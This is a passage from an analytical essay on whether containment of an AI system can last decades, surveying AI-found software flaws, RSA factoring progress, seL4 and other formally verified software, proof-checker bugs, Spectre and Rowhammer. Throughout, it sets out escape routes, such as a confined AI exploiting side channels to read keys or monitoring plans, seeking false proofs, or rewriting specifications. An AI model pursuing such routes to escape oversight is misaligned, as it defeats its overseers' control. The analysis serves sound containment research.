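Those studies all cover a period when finding a subtle flaw took weeks of work and few people had the skill to do it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that turned out to be very good at this work. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran copies of the model on the source code of well-known programs and asked it to find security flaws. It found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and it found almost all of them without human help after the first instruction.

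The oldest flaw was in OpenBSD's networking code and let a remote attacker crash the machine. Carlini and colleagues put its age at 27 years, while Bluhm, who works on OpenBSD's security fixes, put it at 24. The search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

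The result was embarrassing for OpenBSD, which is known for its security, but it also partly supported that reputation. The most serious flaw found in a thousand runs let an attacker crash the system but not control it, so OpenBSD's count of remote holes did not change. Someone containing an AI could reasonably prefer a system with that result to one that nobody had searched for flaws. Developers have released stronger models since April, though, so the search already needs repeating.

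The same researchers found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing library that testers have fuzzed thoroughly and written research papers about. The underlying mistake dated from 2003 but became dangerous only in 2010, when developers reorganised the code around it. Human reviewers and fuzzers had missed it since then. Maintaining a containment system for decades carries the same risk, because a change that looks correct can make a dormant error dangerous.

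Models' ability to attack software also rose abruptly. Carlini and colleagues asked models to turn known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's earlier model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for this. A team that had estimated its sandbox's failure rate by testing it against Opus 4.6 would have had to redo the estimate within months.

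At first, developers could not fix flaws as fast as they were found. In April they had fully patched less than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Attackers can also act quickly once a flaw becomes public. Attacks on one flaw in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers, began within nine hours of its disclosure in November (Markovic, 2026, *OpenSSH flaw exploited in the wild just hours after disclosure (CVE-2026-123158)*). Bluhm said OpenBSD can release a fix within hours of a report, while coordinating secrecy with other vendors can delay a fix for up to half a year.

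An air gap would keep those outside attackers away from a contained machine, but the machine's software would still become outdated. If the operators replace the model inside with a newer one, the new model may have learned in training about flaws published since they last updated that software.

LWN's *Firefox* (2026) reported that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, was optimistic as a result. It argued that attackers have long had the advantage because they could spend months of costly expert effort on finding a single flaw, and that defenders can remove this advantage once every flaw is cheap to find. It also said that an elite human researcher could have found every flaw it had seen. Carlini and colleagues likewise expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the end, after a transition that may be tumultuous.

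Readers of LWN, a news site for free-software developers, were less sure. One asked how many false reports the developers had to discard to reach 271. Others argued over whether the total showed an advance on Opus 4.6, which had found 22 flaws fixed in Firefox 148, since nobody had run the two models on the same code under the same conditions. For containment, that comparison matters less than the fact that Firefox still had at least 271 flaws a machine could find after years of expert review and testing.

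### Do flaws run out?

The most encouraging evidence comes from curl, a program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and televisions and has more than twenty billion installations. Its developers had already scanned it with several AI tools, which led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. In May 2026 someone with access to Mythos Preview used it to scan 178,000 lines of curl's code. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, by curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg, describes the results. The scan reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but curl's security team rejected three as false alarms, classed a fourth as an ordinary bug, and accepted one, of low severity.

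Stenberg saw no evidence that the new model was much better than its predecessors and called the excitement about it mainly marketing. That judgement fits curl better than it fits Firefox or OpenBSD. Earlier tools had already found curl's easy flaws, and the rest were harder to find, so even a much stronger model could return a short list. The scan suggests that repeatedly finding and fixing flaws works, but it does not show that curl is free of them. Stenberg did not think it was, and new reports of suspected problems arrived while the article was still in draft.

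A fixed piece of code has a finite number of flaws, and a careful repair usually removes one without adding another, so developers could in principle remove them all. But developers who keep adding features also keep adding flaws, and a better search method can find flaws in code where earlier methods had stopped finding any. An attacker may also need only one flaw, so defenders have to find nearly all of them. If a program has 200 flaws and its developers find 95% of them, 10 are left.

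Bernstein's explanation of qmail's record suggests a way around this. If a program has one bug in every *N* words, a computer holding 10,000*N* words of code has about 10,000 bugs, and some of those are security holes. Engineers can lower the bug rate or write less code. Qmail 1.0 had about 118,000 words of code, while the version of Sendmail current at the time had 210,000. Engineers can also arrange the system so that most of the code cannot violate the security requirements whatever it does, leaving only a small trusted part to get right. Bernstein thought that merely restricting a program's privileges had not helped qmail at all, because it limits the damage from some holes but almost never removes them.

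Curl's record gives a crude estimate of how small that trusted part would need to be. Its developers have published 188 vulnerabilities, and it now has 176,000 lines of code, or one known vulnerability for roughly every 940 lines. At that density, a barrier of 10,000 lines would contain about 11. If its engineers could reduce the density to a hundredth of curl's, the expected number would be about 0.1, and there would be roughly a 90% chance that the barrier had no flaw of this kind. The estimate leaves out undiscovered flaws in curl and everything underneath the barrier. It still shows why eliminating every flaw is a realistic aim for a few thousand frozen lines but is unlikely to work for a whole operating system, which has millions of lines and changes every few months.

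### Erosion that can be forecast

Cryptography also weakens over time, but much more predictably. RSA, a common method of encrypting data and signing software, is secure only while nobody can find the two prime numbers whose product forms the public key. Researchers measure progress by factoring published challenge numbers. The record was 829 bits from February 2020 until September 2026, when it was broken twice in 16 days, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026). Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September with the company's coding agent, Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors and used otherwise idle machines.

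The longer history makes this apparent collapse less surprising. Researchers first factored a 512-bit challenge number in 1999. A straight line from that result through the 829-bit record would have reached about 930 bits by September 2026. After six years without a new record, the agents' result came most of the way back to that trend.

The number field sieve, the best published method for ordinary computers, factors a number *n* with work roughly proportional to exp[1.92 (ln *n*)^(1/3) (ln ln *n*)^(2/3)]. The formula gives a fair idea of how the work compares between key lengths, but it is too rough to predict the exact amount.

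| Key length | Status | Work compared with 829 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | Record from February 2020 | 1 |
| 862 bits | Factored on 3 September 2026 | 2.6 |
| 896 bits | Factored on 19 September 2026 | 7 |
| 1,024 bits | Common in older equipment | 200 |
| 2,048 bits | Usual minimum today | 230 billion |

Weis said that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large fleets of graphics processors. The table makes this plausible, since breaking such a key takes only about 30 times as much work as the September record. Breaking a 2,048-bit key takes about 35 billion times as much work as that record. If the computing power available for an attack doubled every two years, it would take around 70 years to grow by that factor.

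Keepers have no such formula for an operating system, where a single discovery can make a hopeless attack easy overnight. For the parts of a box that depend on cryptography, such as the signatures that show an update is genuine, they can easily add decades of margin by using a longer key. The forecast holds only while nobody finds a better method, and a large quantum computer would break RSA at any practical key length. Keepers who saw that coming could replace the keys that sign their updates. But if a thief had already copied the model's encrypted weights, and RSA protected the encryption key, the keepers could not stop the thief from decrypting the weights once such a computer was available.

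## How far does mathematical proof protect a system?

Engineers can use formal verification to prove that a small program's code meets its specification. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 lines, whose developers finished their proof on 29 July 2009.

The project reports that nobody has found a bug in the proved code since then. People have found bugs in the code around it, in its assumptions about hardware and in the tools that other projects use for proofs. Proof seems to protect the part it covers extremely well, so its value for containment depends on how much of the system it leaves out.

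### From specification to machine code

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that its designers kept only the functions that need full hardware privilege. It shares out processor time and controls which programs can use which memory and communicate with each other. File systems, networking and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. To use anything, a program needs a capability, a token for one particular object such as a page of memory or a channel to another program. A confined program that has no capability for reaching the network driver cannot send it a message.

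Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, described the original proof, which ended at the C code. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, describes how the team later extended it to the machine code that the processor runs. The whole chain has four levels:

1. The abstract specification describes in logical terms what each request to the kernel does, without describing how the kernel does it.
2. The executable specification adds data structures and algorithms. The team wrote a prototype in the programming language Haskell and translated it automatically into Isabelle/HOL, the software that checks the proof.
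3. The C code is the kernel that people compile. The team wrote it by hand to make it fast.
4. The binary is the machine code that comes out of the compiler. A separate tool proves that it means the same as the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler, which has hundreds of thousands of lines and probably has bugs of its own.

A technique called refinement connects the levels. Let *B*(*S*) be the set of behaviours that the specification allows, and *B*(*C*) the set of behaviours that the C code can produce. The team proved that *B*(*C*) ⊆ *B*(*S*), so the code never does anything the specification does not allow. For example, if no behaviour in the specification crashes the kernel, the C code cannot crash it either.

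Code can match its specification exactly and still be insecure, because the specification may allow something harmful. The researchers therefore also proved three security properties. Integrity means a program cannot change data without authorisation, availability means it cannot interfere with other programs' access to resources, and confidentiality means it cannot obtain information without authorisation.

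Anyone confining an AI would want all three properties, but they hold only if somebody has set the system up correctly. If the operators give two supposedly isolated programs write access to each other's memory, for example, the integrity theorem does not apply. For some configurations, the project has also proved the correctness of a program that sets up the system from a written description, according to seL4's page on its proofs, but somebody still has to write that description correctly.

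### What the proof cost

In 2009, the seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, according to *Proof Statistics* by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and was 200,000 lines long, or about 3,500 printed pages. Heiser puts the proved code at 8,500 lines and the effort at 11 person-years, not counting tools that other projects could reuse. The whole project, including design and new research, took about 25 person-years, and the group thought it could repeat the work in under ten.

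Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before the main verification work began, and the verification found another 144. More testing would presumably have found some of those 144, but nobody would have known when to stop, because tests can't show that no bugs remain. A finished proof shows that the code it covers matches its specification.

Mathematical proof does not scale easily to larger systems. Heiser reports that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. A conventional kernel has about a thousand times as much code as a microkernel. If its specification were also a thousand times as long, the proof would take a million times the effort, or around 11 million person-years at the original rate. Dividing a system into modules and proving each one can reduce the effort, but a kernel's parts depend heavily on one another. This is why the seL4 team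 removed everything it could from the kernel before trying to prove it correct.

### What it still leaves out

In 2026 seL4's proofs still cover only a kernel that runs on one processor core. Proofcraft (2026), which seL4's verification leaders founded, reported in April that it was extending the proofs to a design in which each core runs its own copy of the kernel. A server that runs a large AI model has many cores, so the proofs do not yet cover it. They could cover a small single-core machine placed between the server and everything else.

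Coverage also depends on the processor and the kernel's settings. Proofcraft announced a proof of functional correctness (that the code matches the specification) for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm architecture, in April 2024. It announced proofs of integrity a year later and of confidentiality in August 2026. In June 2026 it finished the first correctness proof for a version of seL4 that can strictly limit each program's processor time. That proof is for RISC-V processors, and Proofcraft is now adapting it to Arm. The x86 version that supports virtual machines has no correctness proof.

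Until June 2026, keepers who wanted guaranteed confidentiality also had to choose a fixed timetable for their programs before compiling the kernel, and they couldn't change it while the system ran. That could work for a sealed box, but hardly for a company's working AI systems. Proofcraft has since proved confidentiality for a more flexible arrangement.

Even in a verified configuration, the proof assumes that the boot code, a small amount of assembly code, and the hardware work correctly. Hardware can leak information through timing or corrupt its own memory. The proof also does not cover the drivers and other programs that run on top of seL4. A keeper can put an old Linux driver in its own virtual machine so that it cannot damage anything else. The driver can still misuse any data that passes through it, so it is unsafe to send unencrypted secrets through even an isolated network driver.

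### Seventeen years of seL4

The project runs hundreds of tests for every code change, and people have used seL4 in real products for over a decade. Heiser mentions electric cars and national security systems. In 2021, the US defence research agency DARPA invited people at the hacker conference DEF CON to take over a drone that ran on seL4. Nobody compromised the seL4-based system, which is encouraging, but the conference lasted only a few days.

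The clean record since 2009 is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If there were an 18% chance each year of somebody finding a bug in the proved code, fifteen clean years in a row would still happen about one time in twenty. So the record alone cannot show that the annual risk is close to the 0.1% that a thirty-year box needs. The proof itself is the main reason to expect the record to stay clean, and the record mostly helps by showing that the proof has no obvious hole.

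The seL4 project reports small defects in every unproved part of the kernel, from hardware assumptions to startup code. Release notes from seL4 (2024) described a flaw that could crash Arm systems combining virtual machines with multiple cores, a configuration that had no proof. seL4 (2025) reported another crash bug, present since version 4.0.0, in the x86 version for virtual machines, which was also unproved.

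Two of the security fixes in seL4 version 16.0.0, released on 22 July 2026, also concerned verified configurations. According to the notes from seL4 (2026), a program with enough authority could crash the whole system through a flaw in the code that manages the processor's caches, which the project rated critical. The other flaw could let one program interfere with another's register value when the kernel switched between them. The proof was still valid because it assumes that cache management and switching work correctly, but the assumption about caches had been false in every earlier version of the affected configurations.

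A crash would stop a contained AI rather than free it. The remaining security fix matters more for containment because it closed a virtual-machine escape on x86 processors. A virtual machine could gain the kernel's full privilege, but only with the help of the program that manages it. This configuration had no proof, and the flaw had been in every version since 13.0.0, released in July 2024. Someone who chose seL4 for its proof but ran it in this configuration would have had a serious vulnerability for two years.

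Engineers found several of the problems fixed in version 16.0.0 of the seL4 kernel while extending its proofs to new configurations. For version 17.0.0, the developers audited the code that the proofs do not cover, and they thanked Anthropic for reporting some of the problems they fixed. These fixes make seL4 safer, but the need for them means that the people containing an AI system cannot install a verified kernel and leave it alone for thirty years.

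### Other verified software

CompCert is a compiler with a proof that the programs it produces behave like the C code they come from. Researchers tested it with Csmith, a tool that generates random programs to find compiler bugs. They used about six years of processor time on CompCert, and by early 2011 it was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could not find bugs. Csmith had earlier found bugs in CompCert's front end, the part that first reads the source code, which the proof did not cover.

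A more recent test had a similar result. Ten AI agents had built lean-zip, a file-compression library, in Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author had Claude search the library for flaws over a weekend. The author first removed the proofs and documentation so that Claude would not know the code was verified and give up early. Claude ran 105 million tests and found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

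It did find two other problems. A malformed archive could crash lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had proved correct. The more serious problem was a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program depends on. The error affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and according to the post, a fix was on its way.

One of lean-zip's main theorems also shows how little a correct proof may establish. It guarantees that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. A program that copied its input both times would satisfy the same theorem without compressing anything. lean-zip avoids this problem because it has other proofs about the compression method. But a containment system's specification could leave out something just as basic, and no proof checker would detect the omission.

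The most disputed case is libcrux, a library of encryption code from the company Cryspen. Kobeissi (2026) reported in *Verification Theatre* that thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library had escaped formal verification. Nine were in code without a proof, and one of those had caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs: a wrong constant, a missing mathematical step, a false proof, and an incorrect definition of multiplication that undermined the proofs relying on it.

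Cryspen's Karthikeyan Bhargavan replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), posted on 12 February, a week after Kobeissi first submitted the paper. He wrote that libcrux was a young library whose documentation stated which parts had proofs, and that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. The reply may not cover the four errors in specifications and proofs, because Kobeissi kept revising the paper until June and raised the total to thirteen. Bhargavan also promised clearer documentation, partly conceding Kobeissi's point that people could not easily tell what Cryspen had proved.

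Bhargavan's account of an older library, HACL*, gives better evidence about where bugs occur. Its developers generated 135,000 lines of code from verified sources and added 1,800 lines of unproved support code. In nine years they twice found errors in the specifications. Users found bugs in the support code more often, though it made up just over 1% of the total.

Similar reports come from other fields. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems (programs that run across several computers). Most of the bugs occurred where proved code interacted with unproved code. Gunton, writing for the Ethereum Foundation, described previously unknown gaps in the verification of SP1 Hypercube, software that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly.

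### When the checker is wrong

Developers of proof software try to limit how much of it users have to trust. People or AI systems can search for a proof in any way they like, and a small core program, called a kernel (unrelated to an operating system's kernel), then checks every step. An error in the core, or in anything that can bypass it, could make the software accept a false theorem.

In 2026 the security company Trail of Bits got the proof assistant Lean to accept a few lines of nonsense as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that Lean could evaluate a particular text operation either by following its logical definition or by running compiled code. The two methods gave different answers, and any statement can be proved from the resulting contradiction. The problem affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.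 Lean's developers fixed the part that threatened memory safety within about three hours and the rest within five days.

Trail of Bits said that the core checker was not at fault. The false proof used an option that makes Lean trust its compiler, and a careful reviewer would have spotted that option by listing the proof's assumptions in Lean. The episode is still a warning, because a mathematician would be very unlikely to write such a proof by accident, but an AI system trying to get its code accepted might look for one.

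A second, independently written checker would be a sensible precaution, since a false proof would have to pass both. Klein and colleagues had already pointed out in 2009 that Isabelle could export its proofs for a small separate program to check.

### How the failures add up

These failures had four kinds of cause. In some, the specification was wrong, or the proof did not establish what it was meant to. Others were in code that nobody had proved. In seL4's case, an assumption behind the proof was sometimes false. Finally, the proof software or its runtime could be faulty. Strictly, this is another false assumption, but it can affect every project that uses the same tool.

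| Software | Wrong specification or proof | Unproved code | Broken assumption | Faulty tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 13.0.0 and 14.0.0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| seL4 16.0.0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| lean-zip | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| libcrux and its related library | 4 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| HACL* | 2 | several, not counted | 0 | 0 |
| Lean's compiled evaluation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 13 | 2 | 2 |

The totals are minimums, since they leave out CompCert's front end, the repairs in seL4 17.0.0 and any failures not yet found. Of the 23 failures counted, 13 were in unproved code. But most of the failures in the table come from libcrux and its related library, because Kobeissi searched there for this kind of failure. Without those two libraries, the totals would be two, four, two and two, too few to show that any one cause dominates.

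None of the 23 cases involved code with a sound proof violating a correct specification while the proof's assumptions held. This is logically impossible, so an attacker facing a verified barrier has to find some other weakness. That may still be manageable if the attacker can look for one in the boot code, the drivers and the processor.

The causes also need different remedies. Engineers can prove more of the code, test their assumptions about hardware and use a second checker. A wrong specification is harder to deal with, because no proof can show that a specification captures everything people want from a system. The seL4 team tests even its proved code, partly to check whether the specification describes what the developers intended.

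### Why a change can undo a proof

If nobody changes the code and the assumptions stay true, a proof about a system will hold in thirty years as well as it does today. This gives a proven system an advantage over one that depends on constant repair.

But the theorem applies to one program, and even a small change to that program can affect a large part of the proof. Around 80% of the properties that Klein and colleagues proved concerned invariants, facts that must remain true whatever the kernel does. For example, a kernel may keep a list of programs waiting to run, in which each entry points to the next and the previous one. The team has to show that the code handling the list keeps these links correct and that no other kernel code can damage them.

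A developer who adds a function must therefore show that it preserves every invariant, while one who adds an invariant must check it against every existing function. If a kernel has 200 functions and 100 invariants, there are 20,000 combinations to consider. Doubling both numbers raises this to 80,000. (Real proofs avoid much of this work, but the example helps explain why the effort grows so quickly.)

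Bhargavan calls formal proofs "living artifacts", and Cryspen's developers must verify all the code again before they accept any change. For seL4, adding limits on processor time changed so much of the kernel that the new correctness proof took years.

Hardware changes cause similar trouble. The original seL4 proof was for a processor based on the Armv6 design, which is now mostly obsolete. Researchers had also calculated the longest time the kernel could take to respond, but this analysis went out of date when Arm stopped publishing instruction timings. They have recently redone it for some open-source RISC-V processors. Anyone containing an AI system for thirty years would need to redo such work each time they moved to a different kind of processor, or stockpile enough old parts to avoid moving.

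### Proofs written by AI

AI has made this work much faster. In a June presentation, Lean (2026) described how the computer scientist Ilya Sergey verified the borrow checker of Move, a programming language for digital contracts. A borrow checker checks that programs do not misuse references to data. The verification took Sergey 27 working days with Claude's help, and would have taken an estimated five to six months without it. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but Sergey still had to supply the new ideas.

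Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that by October, Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) puts the proofs at 180 million lines. At the rate of the original seL4 proof, about 18,000 lines per person-year, writing that many lines would take around 10,000 person-years. The project took only a few weeks, but Claude's proofs are probably much more long-winded than a person's, so the comparison exaggerates the saving.

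Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). It also proved that the Linux kernel's version of a common compression method follows the published standard, which goes further than showing that a program does not crash.

The main result covers only 239 particular ways of running the libraries, with inputs under 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs show that the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, but not that it gives the right answer. They also assume a single-threaded program on a simplified model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most servers use x86 or Arm processors, which need different machine code.

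Google DeepMind later proved more ambitious properties. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used a team of AI agents to verify libsignal, the code that implements Signal's encryption. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof showing that the unmodified code has several of the security properties Signal's design is meant to provide. A human guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and the system accepted a proof only if it passed Lean's core checker.

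Those 6.5 million lines depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor behaves, which people have to trust. That is roughly three times the length of seL4's original C code. Someone has to read all 26,000 lines, though not the proof itself, because an error in the specifications or descriptions could make the proof worthless. The proof for Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine, which helps keep virtual machines apart in Amazon's cloud, also depends on long specifications. *Isabelle/HOL* reports that specifications of the processor, the code and the security properties take up much of the engine's quarter of a million lines of proof.

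In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that specification and modelling have become the bottleneck now that proofs are easy to produce. The libcrux errors and the limits on Anthropic's result support this view. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is also very optimistic about the technology, but complains that people mean many different things when they call a system formally verified. A keeper buying a "verified" hypervisor would need to ask which properties the proof covers, for which processor, and under what assumptions.

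AI also helps write specifications. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how AI agents help developers turn published encryption standards into formal specifications and prove that new code follows them. This works best when experts have already agreed on a precise standard. There is no comparable standard for what a confined AI must never be able to do, so the people confining it would have to write one.

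Making proofs less work to produce could still make a big difference over thirty years. If operators can verify a patch in days and a version of the kernel for a new processor in weeks, they no longer have to choose between repairing the containment system and keeping its proof. They would need a trustworthy system to write the proofs, or at least checkers that an untrustworthy one could not fool. They would also have to keep the confined AI away from the specification, because an AI that could rewrite it could get an unsafe system proved correct.

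## Does hardware behave as its specification says?

Processors almost always compute the right answer, but containment also requires that they not leak protected data. The specification that programmers rely on leaves out how long operations take, and researchers have repeatedly used timing differences to read protected data. Hardware also sometimes violates its specification because of interference between memory cells, design errors or defective parts, and a proof about software protects against neither these faults nor timing leaks.

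### What the specification leaves out

An instruction set architecture, or ISA, defines what each of a processor's instructions does to memory and to the registers, the small stores that hold the values in use. Designers may build the processor however they like as long as it produces the results the ISA requires. Reineke (2026) notes in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* that Intel and AMD publish the x86 ISA as prose and pseudocode, while Arm has released a machine-readable version. Proofs about x86 software must therefore start from a formal description of the processor that is unofficial and may contain mistakes.

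The ISA doesn't specify timing, which lets designers make processors faster. Reineke describes a simple processor that takes 32 clock cycles to divide two numbers, or one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. Every answer is correct, but if a program divides by a secret number, anyone who can time the program learns whether that number is one of those two values.

Commercial processors have many more such shortcuts, and manufacturers do not publish enough detail about them for programmers to guarantee that a program leaks nothing. A later processor may introduce a new leak without breaking any guarantee in the ISA. *Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) notes, for example, that the proofs for the verified encryption library HACL* assume that multiplying two integers always takes the same time, which is false on some Arm and older Intel-compatible processors.

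One exception is RISC-V, an open ISA that any company may use, which has an optional extension that covers timing. According to RISC-V International's *Zkt Extension* (2024), a processor with this extension runs a listed set of encryption instructions and some common supporting ones in a time that does not depend on the data.

### Why proofs inherit hardware faults

Every proof about software assumes something about the hardware, and a proof stops applying when one of its assumptions is false, as seL4's cache flaw showed.

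Suppose a verified kernel denies a program access to a page of memory because the program lacks the necessary capability. The proof shows that the kernel always makes this check, but it assumes that the kernel's list of capabilities stays as the kernel wrote it and that the processor compares two values correctly. A disturbance in memory can alter the list, and a design error or a defective core can make the comparison give the wrong result.

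Even when a system correctly refuses a request, the time it takes may depend on what other programs have been doing. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains that seL4's verification does not model time, so it cannot support any claim about timing channels.

### Speculative execution

When a processor reaches a branch in a program before the branch's direction has been computed, it predicts the direction and continues. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results. The discarded work leaves traces in the caches, the small fast memories that hold recently used data, and a program can detect those traces by timing its own memory accesses. An attacker who can influence the predictions may get the processor to access data that the attacker's program is not allowed to read.

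Researchers disclosed the first attacks of this kind, Spectre and Meltdown, in January 2018. Intel had sold processors that execute speculatively since the Pentium Pro of 1995, so the weakness had existed for about 22 years. A processor vulnerable to Spectre still conforms to the ISA, because its registers and memory end up exactly as the ISA requires.

The variant called Spectre v2 interferes with the processor's guesses about where a jump will lead. It has the longest record of repairs and renewed failures, and four of the main defences against it are:

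- Retpoline is a way of compiling programs so that they avoid the vulnerable kind of jump.
- eIBRS is a feature of newer Intel processors that should stop ordinary programs from influencing the kernel's predictions.
- IBPB is a command that should clear old predictions when the processor switches between programs.
- Safe RET is a software defence for AMD processors, which developers introduced after researchers found another attack in 2023.

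| Defence | In use from | First published failure | Processors on which it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retpoline | 2018 | 2022 | Intel Core generations 6 to 8, AMD Zen 1 and Zen 2 |
| eIBRS | 2019 | 2022 | Several Intel generations that have the feature |
| IBPB | 2021 on the affected chips | 2024 | Intel Golden Cove and Raptor Cove |
| Safe RET | 2023 | 2026 | AMD Zen 1 and Zen 2 |

Each of these defences went three or four years before somebody published a way past it. Wikner and Razavi's *RETBleed* (2022) showed that the jumps used by retpoline were vulnerable too. Wikner's *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* (2024) reported that IBPB left some predictions in place because of faulty microcode, the low-level software inside the processor, so the hardware did not do what Intel's documentation said it would.

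Manufacturers repaired these flaws, and researchers kept finding more. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Resurrect Spectre v2 Attack Against Intel CPUs* describes a new version of the attack that worked against the Linux kernel on the latest Intel processors of the time. In May 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich reported a way to make Intel processors apply predictions with the wrong level of privilege. AMD's *Privilege Desynchronization* (2025) says that AMD's processors do not have this flaw. *Exploiting Inaccurate Branch History in Side-Channel Attacks* (2025) demonstrated a leak across privilege boundaries with every Spectre defence switched on. Kaspersky's *Virtual-machine escape* explains VMScape, an attack ETH Zurich published later that year, in which an ordinary virtual machine read its host's memory.

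Safe RET failed because of a more general mistake. Trujillo and Yan found in *TONTOU* that recent defences clean up the predictor and then rely on it staying clean until the processor uses it. They showed that this assumption is false on recent AMD and Intel processors. MIT EECS's *New type of attack can slip past the defenses* reports that they tested four processor generations and caused wrong predictions on chips from both companies.

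Trujillo and Yan reported their findings to the manufacturers on 5 February 2026, and the Linux fix followed in June, according to The Hacker News (2026). The findings became public in August. AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026) lists Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected, though nobody has demonstrated the attack on Zen 3 or Zen 4. AMD attributes the problem to Linux's version of the defence rather than to the processor. Without an agreed specification of what a processor may leak, it is hard to say whether AMD is right.

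By the end of September there was another Spectre variant. Kovacs (2026) reported in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* that it targets the compilers that web browsers and operating-system kernels use to produce machine code while a program runs.

All these attacks require the attacker to run code on the same machine. Most outsiders can't do this, but the programs that a contained AI writes may well run there. The attacks let a program read memory but not change it, so a leak does not by itself free the AI. It can, however, expose passwords, keys or what the monitoring software will do next.

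On an AMD Zen 2 machine, Trujillo and Yan's attack read 5.47 bytes per second with about 92% accuracy. At that rate, reading a 256-bit key would take about six seconds, and reading a terabyte of model weights would take about 5,800 years. Other attacks have been hundreds of times faster.

A more lasting repair may be possible. Trujillo, Kotra and colleagues, from MIT and AMD, criticise existing defences as ad hoc and too specific to particular attacks and processors. They propose two software techniques that limit speculatively executed code's access to secrets, whatever caused the wrong prediction. If these techniques work, they should outlast defences aimed at one attack, but nobody has yet had years to try to break them.

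### Rowhammer

Main memory (DRAM) stores each bit as an electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. If a program accesses one row many times in quick succession, cells in nearby rows can lose their charge and their bits can flip. A program can use this effect, called Rowhammer, to change memory it isn't allowed to access, making it more dangerous to containment than a flaw that only leaks data. In 2015, researchers at Google used Rowhammer to gain full control of a Linux machine from an ordinary program.

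Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014) showed in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* that repeatedly accessing one part of a memory chip can flip bits stored nearby. The oldest vulnerable module they found dated from 2010. The memory industry kept packing cells more tightly. The weakest chips in 2014 needed about 139,000 accesses before a bit flipped, but by 2020 researchers had found chips that needed fewer than 10,000.

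In the next generation, DDR4, memory makers added circuits that detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours. *TRRespass* (Frigo, Vannacci and colleagues, 2020) got past these circuits on some modules, and *Blacksmith* (Jattke, van der Veen and colleagues, 2022) did so on every module tested. DDR5 seemed to have solved the problem when *ZenHammer* (Jattke, Wipfli and colleagues, 2024) flipped bits in only one module, but *Phoenix* (Meyer, Jattke and colleagues, 2025) had far more success.

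| Study | Type of memory | Modules tested | Modules with bit flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 2014 | DDR3 | 129 | 110 |
| Frigo and colleagues, 2020 | DDR4 | 42 | 13 |
| Jattke and colleagues, 2022 | DDR4 | 40 | 40 |
| Jattke and colleagues, 2024 | DDR5 | 10 | 1 |
| Meyer and colleagues, 2025 | DDR5, one manufacturer | 15 | 15 |

The studies tested different modules, so the percentages do not form a proper trend, but they do show how misleading an early result can be. Someone who bought DDR5 in 2024 because its failure rate was only one in ten might have owned memory that failed every time in 2025.

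Servers normally use error-correcting memory, which repairs single flipped bits and makes attacks harder. *Exploiting Correcting Codes* (Cojocar, Razavi and colleagues, 2019) showed that this memory does not always stop them. A stronger remedy is to count how often the machine accesses each row of memory, and the DDR5 standard has included this since April 2024. Owners cannot add the counters to memory they already have.

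The processors that run AI models also have this problem. In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar flipped bits in the memory of an Nvidia graphics processor. A single flip could reduce an image-recognition model's accuracy from about 80% to less than 1%. Nvidia recommended switching on error correction, which prevented the flips the researchers had found.

### Errors in the design

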